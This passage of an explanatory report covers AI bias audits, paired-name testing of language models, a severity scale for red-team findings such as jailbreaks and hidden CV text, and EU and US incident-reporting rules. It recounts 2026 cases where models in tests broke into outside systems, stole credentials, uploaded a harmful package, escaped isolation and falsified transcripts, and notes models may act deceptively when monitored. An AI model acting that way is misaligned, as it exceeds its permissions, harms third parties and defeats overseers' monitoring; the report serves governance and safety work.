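If another 30 people in the hiring example had not stated their group, and all of them belonged to the second group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 23 percent (21 of 90, if none were selected) to 57 percent (51 of 90, if all were). The impact ratio could then be from 0.47 to 1.13, before accounting for sampling error. Under the same assumption about missing applicants, 70 percent of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that this assumption is extreme. When they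 assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

Some audits also had little to do with the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and 62 percent of the audits did not identify the job. Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and 16 percent of the reports did so. In one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which will produce similar results for every group regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

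In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When they phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review does not measure how many employers failed to publish a required one.

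Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. They write for DCI Consulting, which carries out these bias audits. The department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and, citing limited resources, declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. This is a serious weakness, because a rejected applicant may not know that the employer used a tool.

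The law remains in force, and enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that its commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority.

### Tests for language models

A general-purpose assistant answers questions rather than selecting people, so an impact ratio often doesn't apply. Testers can instead send pairs of prompts that are identical except for a name or a stated group, and compare the answers. This tests for what the NFHA letter calls disparate treatment, meaning different outputs for identical inputs across legally protected groups.

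For example, a tester gives a model 400 CVs twice, once with names common in one group and once with names common in another, and asks whether to interview each applicant. The model recommends 200 interviews under the first set of names and 184 under the second. The ratio is 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold. That threshold is far too lenient here, because the CVs are identical apart from the names, so the fair ratio is 1.

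Comparing the two answers for each CV gives stronger evidence. If the answer changed for 40 CVs, with 28 changes favouring the first set of names and 12 favouring the second, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2 percent of the time. Some of the changes will be random, and the tester can estimate how many by sending some CVs twice with the same name.

Names also suggest class, age and nationality, so a test with one name per group can't show which of these the model reacted to. Testers need many names for each group and should analyse the results by name as well as by CV. They should also test less direct signals, such as an address or membership of a religious society. A model trained to ignore an explicit statement of religion may still react to such a membership.

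A model can pass every name test and still disadvantage a group. If it marks down CVs for career breaks, it will score the same CV equally under either name, but one group may have more breaks than the other. This is *disparate impact*, and finding it requires comparing outcomes for real or realistic applicants from each group.

For an assistant, testers should also compare refusal rates and the quality of answers. If a model refuses 2 percent of requests from one group and 4 percent of the same requests from another, the ratio of the two groups' answer rates is 0.98, even though the second group gets twice as many refusals. Reporting both refusal rates makes this difference visible. To compare quality, graders can check each answer for accuracy, completeness and tone without knowing the user's group. If the grader is itself a language model, the tester should also swap the names in its input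 to see whether its marks change. Some differences are correct, such as medical advice that depends on the patient's sex, so the grading rule has to define which differences count as failures.

The bias actions in NIST's Generative AI Profile call for benchmarks and comparisons across demographic groups, but leave the choice of measure and the acceptable gap to each organisation. After testing for racial steering in housing recommendations, NFHA concluded that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect this kind of discrimination, so a model can score well on them and still steer buyers. It also warned that a company using another developer's model as a grader may lose its means of comparison if that developer withdraws the model.

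In the EU, a company can run paired tests with invented people without relying on Article 4a, because they don't require data on any real person's ethnic origin or religion. If invented CVs are enough to find and correct the bias, the article's first condition rules out using sensitive data for this.

### The dispute over bias testing in Washington

US federal policy has turned against the legal theory behind the impact ratio. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, workers could challenge a practice that put a group at a significant disadvantage even if the employer did not intend it. The employer then had to show that the practice served a legitimate business purpose, and the workers could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

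On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact claims are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News Service). The office objects that the guidelines base liability on statistical effects alone and "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making". In its view, the law should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are related to the job, and would require workers to prove that the practice itself caused the gap between groups and that an equally effective alternative exists.

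Hill (2026) reports in *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* that civil rights advocates fear the DOJ's opinion will make discrimination harder to prove. Intent is especially difficult to establish with AI, because a developer may not know that its model penalises a group until someone compares the outcomes.

The government's concern about pressure on employers has some merit, because a company that treats 0.8 as a target may be tempted to adjust results by race. But this is a much stronger argument against using the ratio as a quota than against calculating it, since a low ratio is often the first sign that a criterion needs checking.

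The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. In December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to stop requiring employers to report their workers' race and sex, data it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*).

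The Justice Department's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still bring them. The opinion also does not change Local Law 144 or the AI Act. But the end of federal reporting could affect New York indirectly, because the city's rules use the race and sex categories from the EEOC's reporting form and may now need new wording.

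## Grading red-team findings and reporting serious incidents

A company that discovers a failure has to decide how urgently to fix it and whether to tell a regulator. Under incident-reporting laws, whether it must report depends mostly on the harm an event has caused, and companies grade their testers' findings themselves. A company may therefore not have to report a disastrous weakness found in testing as an incident, but may have to report an ordinary classification error that led to a patient's death.

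### Findings, near misses and serious incidents

A *red-team finding* is a failure that testers produce on purpose, such as a successful jailbreak. The incident rules described here do not require a report on a finding that has no effects outside the test. Such a finding may still reach the AI Office, because signatories of the Code of Practice include evaluation results in their Model Reports.

The Code defines a *near miss* as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". For example, a hospital's triage software might mark a patient with a heart attack as low risk, and a nurse might notice in time. Neither the Code nor the AI Act requires a separate report on a near miss, but signatories must reassess their Safety and Security Framework if near misses suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable.

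A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes, under Article 3(49) of the Act:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

If the nurse had missed the error and the patient had died, the event would have met this definition. Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report them to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

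### A severity scale for findings

Companies need their own scale for findings, because the legal definition is no help in deciding which of 200 jailbreaks to fix first. A workable scale gives each finding 0 to 3 points on four factors:

| Points | Possible harm | Ease of repetition | People exposed | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Annoyance or offence | Testers could not repeat it | 1 | Company can undo it at once |
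| 1 | Distress or a small loss | An expert needs hours | 2 to 100 | Reversible within days |
| 2 | Serious injury, or loss of a job, home or loan | A skilled user needs minutes | 101 to 10,000 | Partly reversible |
| 3 | Death or large-scale damage | Anyone can copy it, or it happens in normal use | Over 10,000 | Permanent |

A total of 0 to 3 is low, 4 to 6 moderate, 7 to 9 high and 10 to 12 critical. A finding with 3 points for possible harm is graded at least high, whatever its total. Without this rule, a reply that could lead one user to suicide, but that testers could not reproduce, would score only 6 (3 + 0 + 0 + 3) and count as moderate.

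The total is only a way to sort findings. An increase from 1 to 2 points may not mean the same for harm as for ease of repetition, so a company should keep the four scores alongside the grade.

Security teams have a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score covers how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much this damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. CVSS suits a chatbot flaw that leaks customer records, but is much less suited to a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, because the answer may expose no private data and damage no computer. OpenAI's policy on security vulnerabilities similarly excludes jailbreaks and directs people to report them through separate channels.

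AI companies have published less about how they grade individual findings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber offence and loss of control. Those estimates cover a model's overall risks, so a team can't use them to rank two jailbreaks. Anthropic has a "critical severity" category for jailbreaks, according to its statement about Fable 5.1. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although OpenAI told the institute that its response plans included escalation thresholds.

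### Grading three findings

Suppose two reviewers separately grade three findings. In the first, a short phrase makes a popular chat assistant insult its users. In the second, hidden text in a CV makes a screening tool rank that applicant first. In the third, an expert spends several hours on a jailbreak that gets usable help with a dangerous pathogen. The scores below are for harm, repetition, people and reversibility, in that order.

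| Finding | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, moderate | 0 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, moderate |
| Hidden text in CVs | 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, high | 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 9, high |
| Pathogen jailbreak | 3 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 10, critical | 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8, high |

In the CV case, reviewer A assumes that other applicants lose an interview and the employer can still correct the ranking, while reviewer B assumes that somebody loses a job and the employer has already filled it. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, and the grade is the same.

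The reviewers graded the pathogen jailbreak differently because reviewer A counted the people an attack could harm, while reviewer B counted the few users skilled enough to repeat the jailbreak. Reviewer B's method counts the attacker's skill twice, since ease of repetition already covers it. The company should define "people exposed" as potential victims and regrade earlier findings using that definition. Until reviewers settle a disagreement, the company should act on the higher grade.

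The company should record both sets of scores before the reviewers discuss them, then the final grade and the reason for it. The Code's glossary gives reporting the agreement between human graders as one way to show that an evaluation avoids labelling bias. Simple agreement can be flattering, however. Suppose the reviewers grade 100 findings as either urgent (high or critical) or not, and each marks 30 as urgent. They agree on 80. If they had graded at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 58 (0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

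kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, so the reviewers achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance agreement. The 20 disagreements show where the wording is vague, as they would for a rule for grading outputs.

### Reports under the Code of Practice

Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents involving a signatory's model. Under Measure 9.1, as well as doing its own monitoring, the company checks sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It also tells users and the businesses that build on its model how to report an incident to the company or the authorities.

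Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information:

1. the start and end dates
2. the harm and the people affected
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the available material on the model's involvement
6. what the company has done or intends to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around
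9. related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The initial report has to cover only the first seven items, and if the company doesn't yet know something, it says so in the report. This helps it meet the short deadlines in Measure 9.3, which are 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other kinds of serious harm.

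The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company only has to think it reasonably likely that the model caused the harm. The Code allows late reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

Until the incident is resolved, the company updates its report at least every four weeks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its model took part in a serious cybersecurity breach. The initial report is due by 6 March. If the company files it that day, updates are due by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July.

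"Resolved" means the company has adopted measures to repair the harm where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The company therefore has some control over when the 60 days begin, but it has to write more updates if it delays.

Measure 9.4 requires the company to keep its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. The Code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to wait for legal certainty before filing.

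The five-day category goes beyond the definition in Article 3(49), which does not mention cybersecurity. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, October 2026), the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. Providers outside the Code have no fixed number of days to report, but Article 55 requires them to do so "without undue delay".

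### Article 73 and high-risk systems

Article 73 has similar time limits but different recipients and triggers. A provider must report an incident immediately after establishing that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The normal deadline is 15 days from when the provider learns of the incident or, "where applicable", from when the deployer does, according to the EU AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024).

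The reference to the deployer could leave the provider less time to report. If a hospital learns of an incident on 1 March but tells the provider on 10 March, the provider may have only until 16 March to report it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) doesn't settle the point, because one paragraph mentions awareness by the "provider/deployer" and another mentions only the provider. Providers can reduce the risk by contractually requiring deployers to report problems to them within a day.

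The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The 2-day limit also applies to a *widespread infringement*, broadly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The Commission considers a widespread infringement reportable under Article 73 only if it is also a serious incident.

The draft guidance, published for consultation in September 2025, explains many of the terms in the definition. The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version. The draft counts a system as malfunctioning if it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. A drop in the payslip reader's accuracy on printed scans from the declared 90 percent to 80 percent would be a malfunction, but the provider would have to report it only if it led to one of the listed harms.

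Serious harm to health includes hospitalisation and even temporary impairment of a bodily function. An infrastructure disruption can be irreversible if, for instance, an operator loses patient records it cannot reconstruct. A provider that is still unsure after two days whether a disruption is irreversible should submit an initial report anyway. For property, the draft sets one of the few numerical thresholds in this area. The damage should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price, and it must also leave the property unfit for its intended purpose.

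The draft is much narrower on fundamental rights. It would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", such as a hiring tool that excludes candidates by ethnicity. The Act contains no such condition. The Commission argues that the condition follows from the word "serious" in "serious incident" and keeps minor cases from overwhelming the authorities. The condition is sensible, but a provider that relies on it runs some legal risk until a court confirms it. The draft also gives a single wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect harm, but this seems to illustrate causation rather than the reporting threshold.

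Causation can be indirect, as when a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis because a system misread a scan. But the Commission would exclude harm that results from users' unexpected errors. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, since medical-device law has its own reporting rules.

The provider must investigate without delay. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the causes. Overwriting logs or installing an update could breach this rule, so the provider needs to preserve the evidence before starting repairs.

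### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws apply to far fewer events. As Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain, California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a *critical safety incident*. It has four categories:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, if this causes death or bodily injury
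- harm from a catastrophic risk, the laws' term for mass casualties or billion-dollar damage
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last category can apply before anyone is hurt. It excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, so developers need not report such red-team findings. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may not know whether an event involved deception or increased catastrophic risk until someone investigates. Requiring a report only after the developer establishes those facts defeats much of the purpose of early reporting.

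California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From January 2027, New York will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer covered by several of these laws could simplify its procedures by applying the 24-hour and 72-hour limits everywhere.

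A Californian report needs much less detail than one under the Code. According to LawAI, the developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. It does not have to provide a root cause analysis or a follow-up report.

The table shows the deadlines for all these duties. The Article 73 limits apply once the high-risk duties take effect.

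| Rule | Event or report | Deadline | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | Same |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same |
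| Code of Practice | Updates on an unresolved incident | At least every 4 weeks | The company submits the initial report |
| Code of Practice | Final report | 60 days | The company resolves the incident |
| Article 55, outside the Code | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Not specified |
| Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or widespread infringement | 2 days | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
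| Article 73 | Death | 10 days | Same |
| Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days | Same |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| California SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred |

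### The 2026 cybersecurity test incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. The models obtained credentials and user data in some cases, and one uploaded a harmful software package that 15 outside systems ran. Anthropic reported no deaths or physical injuries.

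The events began as tests but were no longer only red-team findings once they affected outside organisations. Whether they were serious incidents depends on which text applies.

They probably were not serious incidents under Article 3(49). The affected companies apparently were not critical infrastructure, and LawAI notes that "property" in this definition seems to mean physical objects. A reviewer could argue that taking personal data breached obligations that protect fundamental rights. However, the most data known to have been taken at once was several hundred database rows, which may not be the "large scale" that the Commission looks for with high-risk systems.

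Under the Code, which Anthropic has signed, the case for reporting is much stronger. The Code's examples of serious cybersecurity breaches include "cyberattacks" and the theft of a model's weights, including by the model itself. A model's attack on someone else's computer therefore plausibly counts too, even though the Commission's guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which could mean only attacks on the model. LawAI reaches the same conclusion about the July 2026 case in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

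"Serious" is still undefined. LawAI's indicators of seriousness in the OpenAI case include the models' escape from isolation, the roughly 1,200 agents involved and the falsified transcripts. Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open, acted alone and did not try to hide their actions. Anthropic's incidents were milder by those indicators, but unauthorised access to several companies' production systems is hard to describe as minor.

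It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagree about how this exemption applies when a model gets out of a supposedly closed test. Commitment 9 covers "the entire model lifecycle", which, according to the Code's recitals, includes development before release. This supports reporting incidents involving models that Anthropic intended to sell.

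The case for applying the Act is weakest for the incident involving an internal research model that Anthropic does not plan to release generally. LawAI argues that the whole Hugging Face incident fell within the Act because it involved a model OpenAI did release. Anthropic's research model acted alone, so that argument doesn't apply here. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so that test would be harder to treat as closed research.

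According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found signs of internet access on 23 July and identified the first three incidents the next day. If the five-day limit applied and ran from 24 July, an initial report was due by 29 July. Anthropic disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The next day, Commission officials told reporters that Anthropic and OpenAI had both informed them before publication, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*. Their statement doesn't establish whether Anthropic met the deadline or whether its briefing counted as a formal report. The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, so the five-day period would have started about seven months after the event.

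Companies appear to differ on which incidents they report, and even one company may not be consistent. OpenAI filed an EU report about agents that took over a German wiki, although TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* found no demonstrated harm and no clear legal basis for the report. Yet LawAI says OpenAI did not report an earlier case in which its agents flooded a software registry with packages, some of which tried to steal credentials. A signatory that is unsure whether an incident counts as serious would do better to file a short initial report within five days than to spend that time debating the question.

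By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for further details on how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Anthropic also changed its grading of the events. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and reasoned in a biased way. It rated several aspects of their behaviour from green to red and called these ratings subjective. The revision did not change the harm that outsiders suffered or the date on which Anthropic learned of it, so a company should record those facts separately from its judgement of the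 cause.

Article 73 almost certainly did not apply, because these were tests of general-purpose models, not uses of high-risk systems. In the United States, the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. California's law had, but it probably did not require a report. The incidents fall outside its three categories that require harm. Anthropic's weak evidence that Mythos 5's written statements did not match its internal state could be relevant to the fourth category, but Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, and the law also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.

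California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs state officials to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that covers loss of control of the kind seen in the Hugging Face case. LawAI wants developers to report an autonomous cyberattack by a model, or a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, whether or not harm results. It also proposes requiring them to report near misses. Under LawAI's first proposal, Anthropic would probably have had to report its incidents without first deciding how serious they were.

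## Monitoring after release and recording corrective action

A company can report only the incidents it finds, and some go unnoticed for months. EU rules therefore require companies to keep looking for failures after release and to correct those they find, but largely let them decide how and how often to check.

### The duties to monitor

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a *post-market monitoring system*, a process for collecting data on an AI system's performance after release and throughout its lifetime. Providers gather this data from deployers or other sources and use it to check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

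The process must follow a written plan, which the provider has to write before the system goes on sale because it is part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The amending act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), replaced that requirement with guidance, due by 2 September 2027. The guidance will include a template, but its use will be voluntary so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. Authorities will therefore receive plans in different formats, which will be harder to compare. Providers of systems with listed uses will have only three months between the guidance deadline and the start of the high-risk duties.

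They don't have to wait for it. The plan for the payslip reader could state that lenders will check 200 random payslips a month and that the provider will investigate if accuracy on poor printed scans falls below 85 percent. It could also name who will decide what to do next.

Under Article 26, deployers must also monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions for use, pass relevant findings to the provider and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authority and stop using it. A lender can monitor a system properly only if the instructions contain usable figures.

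Samwald and colleagues set out the monitoring commitments for general-purpose models with systemic risk in Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice. Signatories monitor a model to find out whether its risks have become unacceptable and whether its Model Report needs an update. Signatories that run products built on their own model must also monitor the model in those products.

The measure lists 11 example methods, which companies must take into account but need not all use:

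- collecting feedback from users
- providing reporting channels, which may be anonymous
- providing incident reporting forms
- paying outsiders for the flaws they report (bug bounties)
- setting up community evaluations and public leaderboards
- talking frequently with the people affected
- watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media
- supporting outside research
- logging inputs and outputs in ways that preserve privacy
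- recording breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow
- monitoring what outsiders can't see, such as a model's hidden reasoning.

Most of these methods depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. None requires the company to calculate a rate.

Signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, including the written reasoning of both where available. Access to both versions lets evaluators check whether a model is harmless in itself or only because of its safeguards. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow rules such as not misusing user data. They can delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days, unless a longer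 period is exceptionally necessary. The access requirement does not apply to models that qualify as similarly safe or safer.

### Estimating a harmful content rate in live traffic

Suppose a chat assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month, and an automatic filter flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 flagged conversations and find that 400 are harmful. They also read a random sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations and find 1 that is harmful. The company scales each result up to the size of its group:

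| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Harmful | Estimated total | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 4,000 | About 3,700 to 4,300 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 198 | About 5 to 1,100 |

harmful content rate = (4,000 + 198) / 1,000,000 = 0.42 percent

The intervals use the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method, which suits very small counts. The unflagged group contributes less than 5 percent of the estimate but has the wider interval, even though reviewers read five times as many of its conversations. Combining the two intervals gives a range of roughly 0.38 to 0.52 percent for the overall rate.

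Each unflagged conversation reviewed represents 198 in the traffic. A second reviewer should check the one conversation judged harmful, because if that judgement is wrong, the estimate of harmful unflagged conversations falls to zero. Reading 20,000 unflagged conversations and finding 4 harmful ones would give the same estimate, with an interval of about 50 to 500. Sampling more heavily from conversations that the filter scored just below its threshold, and weighting the results to account for this, would take less reading.

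A company that counted flags would report a rate of 1 percent, more than twice the estimate. If it counted only flagged conversations that were harmful, it would report 0.40 percent. That is close to the estimate, but the company would have no way of knowing it. On these figures, the filter could be catching anywhere from about 78 percent of harmful conversations to nearly all of them.

The conversations the filter misses may also be the most important ones, such as those involving a new jailbreak or a language it handles badly. Suppose a jailbreak that the filter doesn't recognise adds 3,000 harmful conversations. The filter-only rate would stay at 0.40 percent while the real rate rose to about 0.72 percent. A random sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations would contain about 16 harmful ones instead of 1.

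### Telling a real change from noise

If reviewers find 3 harmful conversations among the 5,000 unflagged ones the following month, up from 1, and nothing else changes, the estimated rate rises from 0.42 to 0.46 percent. This is little evidence of a real increase, because with an unchanged rate, four cases would split 3 to 1 or more unevenly between the two months about 63 percent of the time. A rise from 1 case to 16 would be strong evidence, because chance would produce a split that uneven less than 0.1 percent of the time.

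More frequent checks produce more false alarms. A company that tests for a change every week at the 5 percent level can expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes (52 × 0.05 = 2.6). Factories have long used a stricter limit of three standard errors from the normal level. If results are normally distributed, weekly checks against this limit would produce a false alarm about once in seven years, but the company would be slower to notice small changes.

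A real change in the rate may not come from the model, since a new group of users or an event in the news can change what people ask for. The company can check for this by running a fixed set of prompts every month. If those results stay the same while the live rate rises, users' requests have probably changed.

The number of reported jailbreaks also rises when a company gets better at finding them or starts paying for reports. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 jailbreaks in March and 150 in April, after the company installs a better detector. The company then runs the new detector on March's stored conversations, and reviewers confirm 140. With the same detector, the increase is only from 140 to 150, which could easily be due to chance. If the company has already deleted the March conversations, it can instead run both detectors on the same conversations for a month. Without such a comparison,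 a team judged by the number of jailbreaks has a reason to keep the worse detector.

### What NIST found about monitoring in practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines how organisations monitor AI after release and the obstacles they face. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the largest had 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. (The document gives a total of over 250, but these counts add up to 216.) The researchers also reviewed the literature, expanding an initial set of 23 papers to 87.

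Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into six categories of monitoring, and the researchers sorted extracts from the papers in the same way. The table lists the main gaps and barriers in each category.

| Category | Question | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Too few reliable reference answers; gradual decline is hard to detect; no established baselines |
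| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across different parts of the infrastructure; hidden costs |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Little knowledge of who the users are, what they intend and how the system changes their behaviour |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Models may behave deceptively when monitored |
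| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and policies? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service; complex, changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs miss harm spread thinly over many people |

Other problems affected every category. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and didn't know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. They were unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Developers often don't know how their customers use a model, and customers may not want to pay for monitoring. Human review is expensive and hard to expand as quickly as a product's user base, and qualified staff are scarce.

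Human factors had the longest list of problems and made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the area. One participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. A count of complaints is therefore a poor substitute for a random sample.

The study draws on invited participants and selected papers, so it can't establish how common each problem is. It also recommends no particular method. Its open questions include how often to monitor, who should do it and who is responsible for fixing what they find. Participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, but the study proposes none. A company with a NIST-aligned programme can use the six categories as a checklist but still has to design its own measurements. In its summary of the study, NIST says it is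 still evaluating how best to support monitoring.

### Privacy and downloadable models

The duty to monitor does not override privacy law. Under the amended Article 2(7), EU law on personal data, privacy and confidential communications applies to personal data that companies process in connection with the Act. The company in the live-traffic example therefore needs a lawful basis for having reviewers read 6,000 conversations.

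Random sampling helps because those 6,000 are only 0.6 percent of the traffic. The company can also remove names before the review, delete the text soon afterwards and keep only the date, category and grade. However, early deletion prevents it from running a new detector on old conversations, which it should consider when setting its retention period.

Removing names may not be enough to hide the identity of an AI agent's user. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of the agent's activities could help outsiders identify that person. Contracts can also restrict monitoring by barring the provider from sharing information from a business customer's logs or reading its conversations. If customers with such contracts account for 30 percent of the traffic, the measured rate describes only the other 70 percent, and the provider should say so when it reports the figure.

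Developers that release a model's weights for download see very little of how people use it. One workshop participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Developers can still watch forums and malware collections, pay for reports of flaws and ask hosting companies for data. These sources can show that misuse is happening, but not how often. Independent evaluation is easier, because anyone with suitable hardware can test the weights.

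### The duty to correct, withdraw or recall

Article 20 of the AI Act applies when a provider has reason to believe that its high-risk system does not comply with the Act. The provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall returns systems to the provider or takes them out of use. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

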